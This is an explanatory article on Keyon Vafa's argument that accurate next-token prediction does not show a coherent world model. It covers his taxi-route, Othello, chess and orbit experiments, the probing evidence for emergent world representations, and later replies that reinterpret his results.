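# Keyon Vafa on why accurate AI predictions do not show an understanding of the world

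## What Vafa claims and the view he disputes

Keyon Vafa is a machine-learning researcher who studies what AI models learn about the world when they are trained to predict what comes next. He argues that a model can do a task almost perfectly without a coherent picture of the world behind it, and that such a model may fail when the task changes slightly. Other researchers have looked inside networks of the same kind and found what seems to be such a picture. Vafa has a PhD in computer science from Columbia University, and the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *Keyon Vafa* page lists him as a 2023 postdoctoral fellow. NYU's *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, which announces a March 2026 talk, still lists him at Harvard.

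Vafa's subject is generative models, which produce a sequence by predicting what comes next, adding the prediction to the sequence and predicting again. The sequence may be text, moves in a game or driving directions. Each unit, such as a piece of a word, a move or a turn, is called a token. Most of the models in this dispute are transformers, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. When a transformer is trained on records of the board game Othello, its training data contain only lists of moves, without the board itself.

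The board is an example of a state, meaning the facts about a situation that settle what can happen next. Two games with different openings can arrive at the same position, and from there on the same moves are legal. A world model, in Vafa's usage, is a grasp of such states that shows in behaviour: the network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state and tells them apart if they don't. (Researchers who build robots and game-playing agents also use "world model" for a component that they design to simulate an environment. Vafa is asking about structure that nobody built in.)

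### From good answers to a picture of the world

Vafa worries that people infer too much from fluent output. When something speaks like a human and can write proofs and rhymes, he told the Harvard Gazette for *Does AI understand?* in July 2025, "it's very natural for us to think" that it works from a mental model of the world, as a person would. He has the same worry about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A teacher can learn something about a student from an exam because human learners are alike in many ways. *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, a viewer's notes on his recorded lecture, compares giving a language model such an exam to evaluating a vision model with an eye test. The notes give the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which did very well on the AIME mathematics competition but took 4.11 to be greater than 4.9. Hardly anyone who can do AIME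 problems would make that mistake, so the score doesn't show the same thing about the model as it would about a person.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. For example, thirty variables give 142,506 possible sets of five for predicting an outcome, and quite a few of these sets may do about as well as the best one while suggesting different causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues place their work in this tradition and observe that generative models can also reach the same outputs in different ways.

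Vafa used astronomy to make this point in a series of posts that July. Kepler's geometric rules already gave the positions of the planets, so for someone who cares only about orbits, he wrote, Newton didn't add much. (This is a little generous to Kepler, since Newton's laws also account for the planets' small pulls on one another.) But the same laws explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. As Vafa put it, "Predictions apply to one task. World models generalize to many." A test that checked only planetary positions could hardly distinguish Kepler's rules from Newton's laws.

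A test of understanding therefore has to use cases where a model that lacks it would answer differently from one that has it. Vafa has tested one network that gave good taxi directions in Manhattan until detours came up, and another that predicted orbits without recovering the law of gravity. The practical worry is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. "Incoherence implies fragility," he wrote in June 2024. A model that treats equivalent situations inconsistently must go wrong somewhere, but only experiments can show whether users will run into those errors and how serious they would be.

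### What he leaves open

Vafa doesn't claim to know what understanding is. He told the Gazette there is "definitely no consensus" on that, and the abstract of his talk in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI's Implicit World Models* (2025) says it is unclear how to measure understanding, "let alone how to define it". The narrower term "world model" also lacks a precise definition, according to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a theoretical paper that describes the evidence so far as mixed. As a stand-in for understanding, Vafa's tests therefore measure whether a model respects the states of a domain where researchers already know those states.

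He also grants that language models sometimes pass the sort of test he asks for. He gives the example of asking in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and grass so that the marble balances on top, a question that presumably appears nowhere in the training data. He said a language model gets this right, and the Gazette took the answer as a sign of a working grasp of physics. One correct answer is some evidence of understanding, though weak by Vafa's own standard.

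Vafa also does not argue that transformers can't acquire world models. The 2025 paper asks whether today's models have "made the leap" from accurate prediction to a reliable world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the question of what transformers can represent in theory, citing other researchers' work showing that even shallow ones can represent any system with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the Gazette interview, Vafa called the world models of current language models "lacking" and said good measurements would help improve them. On his homepage, he writes that models without coherent world models can still be useful, depending on how people use them.

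Little of this reached the headlines. MIT EECS's *Keyon Vafa* page lists two MIT News articles on his work. The headline of the first, from November 2024, said that generative AI "doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world", and the summary extended this to "even the best-performing large language models". But most of the evidence came from networks trained only on taxi routes or Othello games, and the eight language models in the study were tested on a single kind of seating puzzle. The second article, from August 2025, was headlined "Can large language models figure out the real world?" That question is closer to what Vafa argues, though he can be blunt himself. He told the Gazette that the taxi network "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan", which is a stronger claim than his own data support, as discussed below.

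### The evidence that world models emerge

Researchers on the other side cite evidence beyond good performance. Their best-known experiment is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of enemy discs between two of their own flips the whole line. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not show directly who holds which square. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

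They then used a representation probe, a small model trained to predict the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Simple linear probes had error rates above 20%. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong at its best layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25% on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from training.

A probe can detect information that the network might never use. So Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board, with one disc flipped, and then checked the network's next predictions. The predictions fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could produce. This is hard to explain if the network has only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

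Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because Li's team trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty, whereas the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify squares that way, its accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to its activity. The network's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones missed) relative to the altered board before this edit, and 0.10 after it.

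Othello is a toy problem. For language models proper, the most cited result comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that the models' internal activity contains linear representations of places and dates. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), though sympathetic to this line of research, caution in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world. The geography may already have been in the text, and showing that the network learned it in any interesting sense would take more work.

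The most confident recent statement comes from Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the Othello task and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy and very similar internal features. They call this "considerably stronger evidence" than earlier work had offered. The agreement between such different networks makes it hard to dismiss the board representation as a quirk of one model or one probe, but the evidence still comes from a small world with precise rules.

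### What a probe can read and what a network does

Both sides' results can be true, because a probe and a behavioural test measure different things. The taxi networks are the clearest example. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on them that identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The same networks often failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. So they had some representation of Manhattan, or at least of where the taxi was, but didn't use it consistently.

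Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain how this can happen. Suppose one part of a network's internal activity holds a perfect record of the state, but the later layers use only the other part. A probe will find the record, even though it has no effect on what the network does. Experiments that edit the activity, like those on Othello-GPT, rule out this extreme case, but the network may still use cruder shortcuts together with its board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this. From about the middle of the game, their network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the Othello network relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics" as well as its internal board.

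Tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its internals sometimes agree. When Vafa and colleagues applied their behavioural measures to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games did well, and it kept producing near-perfect games when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. A second version, which Li's team had trained on a far smaller set of championship games, did poorly and broke down at once when its moves were replaced. Vafa and colleagues report that the older tests rated the two versions about the same. But Li's nonlinear probes of the networks' internals had already been less accurate on the championship version, with an error of 9.4% at the best layer, against 1.7% for the version trained on random games.

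Vafa prefers behavioural tests partly because the inner workings of large models are hard to make out and may not reflect what a model will do with new data. In the lecture notes he allows that a full account of the mechanism would make it easy to judge whether a model understands, but he doubts that one is feasible. He quotes Nanda on the "long tail of random crap" facing anyone who tries to explain 99.9% of a model's performance. The 2025 paper adds two technical objections to probes. First, if several descriptions of the state can be read from the same activity, a probe alone can't tell which of them the network uses. Second, the result depends on how the researcher writes the state down, as the jump from 75% to 99.6% on Othello illustrates. A behavioural test requires knowing only whether two histories lead to the same state. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*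 (2026), which builds on Vafa's approach, also warns that probes may wrongly indicate a sound world model. Editing experiments answer much of the first objection but do little about the second, since the researcher must find the right description before making the edit.

The best argument for looking inside a network is that behaviour can mislead as well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. They say it would be odd to credit this program with a model of the game. They want a definition based on the network's internal computation, which they write as φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Here α turns the world into the network's input, f₁ is the first part of the network's computation, g is a simple readout of the resulting activity, and φ₁ is a simple description taken directly from the world. The network contains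 a world model if applying α, f₁ and g in turn gives the same answer as φ₁. To exclude trivial cases, they add that an equally simple readout must fail on the raw input and on the output. For a model that matters, they also require that the description affect what the network does.

They name Vafa's 2024 paper as an example of the opposite approach, and they are right on the point at issue. Under that paper's definition, a model has recovered the world if it can generate exactly the sequences that the rules allow, so a complete lookup table would qualify. Vafa's criticism there was of models that are nearly perfect. The objection is weaker against his 2025 work, where he asks whether a model can predict perfectly and still have a bad world model, and tests the model by adapting it to new tasks. A table of tic-tac-toe moves would help little with those. The two sides are not hostile to each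 other. Vafa and Kenneth Li, who was first author on both the Othello-GPT paper and the 2025 definition, were among the organisers of *Assessing World Models*, a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

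## The taxi-route model without a coherent map of Manhattan

Vafa's public argument goes back to the 2024 paper, which deals with worlds simple enough that one could in principle list every state. Computer scientists call such a world a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a starting state, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. Vafa and colleagues add a "reject" state, which every illegal move leads to and no move leaves. Board games fit this description, and so does a taxi ride, where the state is the current intersection and the destination.

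For these worlds, they prove that perfect next-token prediction is enough for full recovery, meaning that the model can generate exactly the legal sequences. A sequence is legal when every step is legal, and the model can generate it when every step has a probability above zero. So if the model gives some probability to each legal next token and none to the others after every legal history, it can generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones. This seems to justify the next-token test, which checks how often a model's top prediction is legal.

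But the proof holds only if every prediction is right, and a model can get nearly all of them right without tracking the state. The paper's example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, very few states have a full column, so a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal guess in more than 99% of states.

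### Telling two states apart

In the 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem which implies that if two states of an automaton really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may need more than one move. For example, two Connect-4 boards, X and Y, might have room only in columns 1 and 2. Column 2 has one free place on each board, while column 1 has two free places on X and one on Y. The move "1" is legal on both boards, so it doesn't distinguish them. The sequences "1, 1", "1, 2, 1" and "2, 1, 1" are legal only on X.

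These three sequences form the Myhill-Nerode boundary between X and Y, which is the set of sequences that are legal from X but illegal from Y, and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both. For one pair of larger boards in the paper, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

One can work out a boundary for a trained network as well, by asking which continuations it accepts after one history and rejects after another. Let histories s₁ and s₂ lead to states q₁ and q₂. Write L(q) for the continuations that are legal from a state, M(s) for those the network accepts after a history, B for the true boundary and Bₘ for the network's. Vafa and colleagues then define two scores:

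boundary recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

boundary precision = |Bₘ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ|

The bars count sequences, ∩ keeps what two sets share, and \ removes the second set's members from the first. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network finds, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. Suppose a network distinguishes X from Y only by "1, 1", which is a real difference, and "2, 2", which is illegal on both boards. It has found one of the three boundary sequences, so its recall is 1/3. One of its two sequences is correct, so its precision is 1/2.

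The sequence distinction test measures both precision and recall on histories that lead to different states. The sequence compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. No true boundary separates them, so any difference the network makes between them is an error, and only precision applies. A model has to pass both tests. The Connect-4 guesser treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero.

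Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted only if its probability is above 1%. They also can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 complete continuations after one history and check whether the network also accepts them after the other history. If the network rejects even one token in any of the 30, the pair fails.

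### The taxi networks and their maps

The taxi records, from early 2014, give only where each ride began and ended, not the route the driver took. Vafa and colleagues matched these points to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, then generated the routes themselves. The first dataset has 2.9 million routes, made by finding the shortest path for each ride. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed on 50 versions of the map with made-up traffic. The third has 91 million random walks through the streets and does not use the taxi records. Each route is written as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker.

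On each dataset they trained a transformer with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analysed whichever predicted unseen routes better. This was the small one for shortest paths and the large one for the other two. Given new pairs of origin and destination, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. The older tests also rate all three networks highly, but the new ones do not:

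| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network is the best of the three. It distinguishes states almost perfectly and fails only on compression, for about half the states. But it scores 100% on compression when the continuations are a single turn long, so the inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

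To show the incoherence, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that a network's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections and had the network generate a route for each. Where a route was legal, their algorithm drew the real streets. At the first illegal turn, it added a nonexistent street in the direction the network had given, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue as far as possible before the next error. Added streets could be at most half a mile long, and no intersection could have more than four exits. The main text shows the map for the random-walk network. It has streets labeled northwest that head east, and many streets that would need flyovers.

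The algorithm that reconstructs the map draws a false street for every error, so even a few random errors could make the map look incoherent. As a control, the researchers took routes from the true map and relabelled a random turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The resulting map looked much closer to the real one than the network's map did. This is good evidence that the network's errors aren't random, but the network could still have the right map and sometimes confuse one intersection with another, since those errors would also follow a pattern.

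### What happened with detours

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa described the practical consequence. "If we close just 1 percent of the possible streets," he said, accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment in the paper was different. The researchers closed no streets. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's proposed turn with another legal one, and the network had to carry on from there. The replacement was either random or the legal turn the network rated least likely. The table gives the share of valid routes for both kinds, with random detours first:

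| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

Vafa's 67% roughly matches the result for the shortest-path network, which is, if anything, more striking than he made it sound. That network's training routes average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of rides failed, so a single detour was apparently usually enough to make a ride fail.

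The random-walk network still produced valid routes at least 93% of the time when half its turns were subject to replacement, so MIT's statement that detours made all the navigation models fail is wrong for anything short of the most extreme setting. (The same article describes a transformer playing Connect 4 without understanding the rules, but the paper's example was the uniform guesser, and no one trained a transformer on that game.) The paper's main picture of an incoherent Manhattan comes from this same network. A network can therefore have a compression score of 0.50 and an absurd reconstructed map and still produce valid routes despite many detours. The new metrics and the detour test both rank the random-walk network above the other two, while the next-token test does not. But three networks are a small sample, and there is a simpler explanation for the ranking. Random walks include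 pointless turns, so a network trained on them has examples of recovering from such turns, which shortest paths don't provide.

### Missing map or lost driver

In the most serious reply, *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the same random-walk network. They found a direction in its activity for each intersection. By comparing the network's activity with these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The directions also affect what the network does. When the researchers edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the goal, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection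 instead. The network also represents the streets. Simple probes predicted which intersection a given turn would lead to for 89.2% of legal turns.

The network also has something like a compass pointing to the destination. After the researchers removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the network reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns that make the map incoherent to the way the network stores intersections. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, noise can activate the wrong intersection, and the network then proposes a turn that is legal at that intersection but illegal at the taxi's real position. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still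 has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary training routes and 5.4% in the map test, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns in that test. The pairs of intersections that Vafa and colleagues sampled were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training.

Their compression result is the most damaging to Vafa's interpretation. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had placed both histories at the correct shared intersection. The errors came later, in the sampled continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the goal from at most 4 turns away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So a low score may mean that the network makes errors on long rides, even though it had correctly identified where two routes met.

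This makes it hard to defend Vafa's remark to the Harvard Gazette that the taxi network had no real conception of Manhattan, at least for the random-walk network. His scores still describe the network's behaviour, and getting lost is a real failure for a passenger. The explanation is also incomplete. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%. Vafa and colleagues had also drawn maps from pairs at ordinary training distances, where over 95% of routes were valid. Those maps were incoherent too, though they used 50,000 routes, which gives rare errors more room to accumulate.

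The shortest-path networks look quite different inside. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, and both networks failed nearly every ride in the hardest detour test. The 2024 paper's probe did far better on these networks, so the result depends heavily on the method used to read out the position. Still, Vafa's diagnosis that these networks lack a map seems about right.

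### The threshold and the training routes

How incoherent the random-walk network looks also depends a good deal on the threshold, which is 1% for the headline scores but has no natural value. The network's compression score is 0.16 at a threshold of 10% and 0.79 at 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction scores are still 1.00 and 0.97, which is not far from a coherent map. At 0.0001%, compression rises to 0.99 but distinction recall falls to 0.11, because the network then accepts almost anything. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent, and the other two do badly at every setting.

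A fairer complaint about those two models is that their training data may not have let them learn the map. The shortest-path data contain one route for each ride, so a network that predicted them perfectly would give other legal turns almost no probability and, by the paper's definition, fail to recover the map. Vafa and colleagues anticipated this, so they added noisy routes and random walks. The noisy routes barely helped, even with a 1.5-billion-parameter network and 14 times as many tokens, so the size of the network and dataset alone doesn't explain why random walks worked better.

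The two versions of Othello-GPT show the same pattern. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction precision and recall. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same three measures. Vafa explained to MIT that random play shows the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. This suggests that the failure comes more from the training data than from the transformer. That doesn't help much in practice, because most data on human behavior come from people pursuing goals rather than acting at random.

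Other researchers have changed the training goal. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that a transformer has little need to condense its history into a state because it can always look back at earlier tokens. So they also train it to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, the internal state holds everything in the history needed to predict the future. Beckmann and colleagues compared small random-walk networks with and without this addition. The streets were easier to read from the networks that had it (94.8% against 81.9%), but compression was only slightly better (0.56 against 0.52). On the harder shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports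 better compression from training a network to predict several tokens ahead. An extra constraint on the network's internal states also made it more robust to detours at 1% of turns.

### A stronger opponent, in chess

Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. Their tests need a complete set of rules, which nobody has for most of what people write about. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by András Balogh and Márk Jelasity (February 2026), loosens this requirement. Their method needs only a way to list the legal next moves, however complicated the world behind them, although they tried it on chess, which is still finite. It also needs no probability threshold, because it checks only the move the network selects.

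They also require less of a network than Vafa does. They call a network "sound" if it always chooses a legal move, even if it doesn't accept every legal sequence. They chose this weaker requirement because a 1967 result showed that, even for finite automata, a learner can't in general work out exactly which sequences are legal from examples alone. By that reasoning, the full recovery in Vafa's definition was never a realistic goal without some help beyond examples.

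Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness with opponents that play white and make only legal moves, trying to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent picks the move after which the network assigns the most probability to some illegal reply. They trained 24 networks on six collections of games, using four training methods. The best network made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games, yet none was sound, and most lost nearly every game to at least one opponent. The detour method from the 2024 paper, in which the opponent plays the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, was about as effective as playing random moves. So the taxi detours labelled "adversarial" were probably a fairly mild test.

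The strongest opponent succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games. Illegal moves account for only 45 of those 97 percentage points, because an attack also counted as successful if it made the network declare the game over too early. Wrongly declaring checkmate is still a mistake about the board, but a less glaring one than moving a piece that isn't there.

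Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that a probe decodes from a network and the move the network makes. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe was sometimes less effective than having the network play both sides with its illegal white moves corrected. This seems to conflict with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, although Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a network may make little further use of the board.

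In the researchers' tests, which began from openings in the training data, networks given ordinary next-token training on large collections of purposeful games held up better than those trained on random ones. This seems at first to contradict Vafa's result. But the strongest opponent's success rate against a network trained on 16 million human games rose from less than 40% to 86% when the games began instead with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side.

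## The orbit model that did not recover Newton's law

The taxi and chess tests check whether a network makes mistakes on the task it was trained for. In the lecture summarised in *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, Vafa asks whether perfect predictions on that task would be good enough, and his comparison of Kepler and Newton suggests they would not. Both predicted orbits well, but Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that Newton offered ideas "that were able to generalize to new tasks". So in 2025 his group switched from testing single tasks to studying how models adapt to new ones, which Vafa (2025) said "better captures what we want from foundation models".

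A foundation model is normally a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Networks trained only on orbits or only on Othello don't really fit that definition, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* avoids the term. But Vafa and colleagues define it more loosely, as anything that takes a dataset and returns a function for making predictions, which is all their test requires.

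### The inductive bias probe

Many functions can fit a small dataset. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose. In his 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, David Wolpert showed, roughly, that no learner beats another on average if any function could have produced the data, so each does well only on the functions its inductive bias suits. Vafa's idea is that a model's inductive bias reveals its world model. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should fill gaps in the data from a new physics problem with functions of mass, position and velocity.

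The inductive bias probe tests this in a world whose states the researchers know. In its simplest form, they give every state an output of 0 or 1 at random, then fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) on a few histories labelled with those outputs. They record what the copy predicts for other histories, then start again with a fresh copy and new random outputs. After 100 rounds they compare the predictions for pairs of histories, using two scores:

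R-IB = E[1(m(x₁) = m(x₂)) | φ(x₁) = φ(x₂)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m(x₁) = m(x₂)) | φ(x₁) ≠ φ(x₂)]

Here x₁ and x₂ are histories, φ(x) is the state a history leads to, and m is the function the copy has learned. 1(...) is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs and rounds. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, meaning it treats histories that lead to the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. They correspond to compression and distinction in the taxi tests.

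Vafa explained the simplest of these worlds to MIT as a frog that sits on a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on the left one. The histories "right" and "right, stay" both leave it on the right pad, so a learner that tracks the frog's position always gives them the same output, and its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 1/2, because two pads with random outputs have the same output half the time. A learner that gives every history the same output has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. A learner that chooses the output for each history by coin toss gets 1/2 on both.

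Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The frog-tracker gets 1 on both R-IB and D-IB, while the coin-tosser gets 0 on R-IB but 1 on D-IB. A high D-IB is therefore informative only alongside a high R-IB, which matters for the Othello results below.

When the outputs are continuous quantities such as forces, predictions can't be expected to match exactly, so the probe measures how closely the predictions for one input agree with those for another. It compares this agreement with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

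### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for unseen systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

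To probe the model, Vafa and his coauthors made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The outputs were simple linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Copies of the model fine-tuned on these datasets often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Under Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different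 formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas don't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times for the oracle, which looked up the two most similar known states.

According to their appendix, the five samples that Vafa and colleagues call "galaxies" are random draws from one pool of predictions, all made by a single fine-tuned network. There is no difference between the galaxies for the network to respond to. The formulas probably differ because no simple formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different bad one each time. That still means the network didn't recover Newton's law, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each galaxy.

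### Whether the data reveal a planet's mass

It is also unclear whether the model could have inferred the planets' masses from its data. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its path hardly does. A pebble in Jupiter's orbit would move almost exactly as Jupiter does. The star's mass affects how fast the planets orbit, but a planet's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. The simulation omits the pulls between planets, which leaves only the pull on the star. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins across 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. A typical planet in their simulation would move its star by less than 0.0001 AU, which is less than a hundredth of a bin.

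So for most planets, the sequences seem to contain no usable information about a quantity that varies 10,000-fold between planets. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly couldn't have computed these forces from the orbits alone.

This weakens the larger test more than the test on our own solar system. In the solar system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. That removed the effect of mass, so the network only had to get the direction and the inverse-square relation to distance right, and it did not. In the larger test, they added two labelled moments from each test system to the training data. Masses don't change along an orbit, so even one label is enough to determine the scale of the forces. But the network had to learn that scale for 1,000 systems through fine-tuning, while the oracle received the masses as inputs, so the comparison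 favours the oracle.

The appendix also describes a check that largely avoids this problem, although its stated purpose was to see whether a simpler setting would help. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, with positions measured from the centre of mass. The lighter body in such a pair has the wider orbit, so the mass ratio can be calculated from the positions. The researchers also gave the network two labelled points from each trajectory to make constants such as mass easier to learn. Its inductive bias was still poor, and the regression returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r). This law is also wrong, although its force does weaken with distance.

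A network can recover both the law and the masses if it has richer data and more help. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on the observed motions of the Sun, planets and moons, which do pull on one another. But they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it only had to find the masses and the formula for gravity.

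### Kepler's model or Newton's

The most detailed reply to the orbit result is *From Kepler to Newton*, by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), who first blame the division of coordinates into bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn during training which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the coordinates off these lists in the network that Vafa's team had released, and it reached an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that without an accurate map of positions, the network can't work out distances or any force that depends on them.

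They then studied the problem in a simpler setting, a point moving back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

so the data must grow slightly faster than the number of bins just to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens, while cutting the number to 128 helped dramatically. Very few bins make the predictions coarse, however.

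The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up as the network makes new predictions from its earlier ones, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to correct such errors and beat the best version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

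The model still didn't learn Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is Kepler's approach, which fits a curve to the whole path and continues it. In Newtonian mechanics, the two most recent positions are enough to work out the next if the time step is small. So Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions. The R² for force rose to 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

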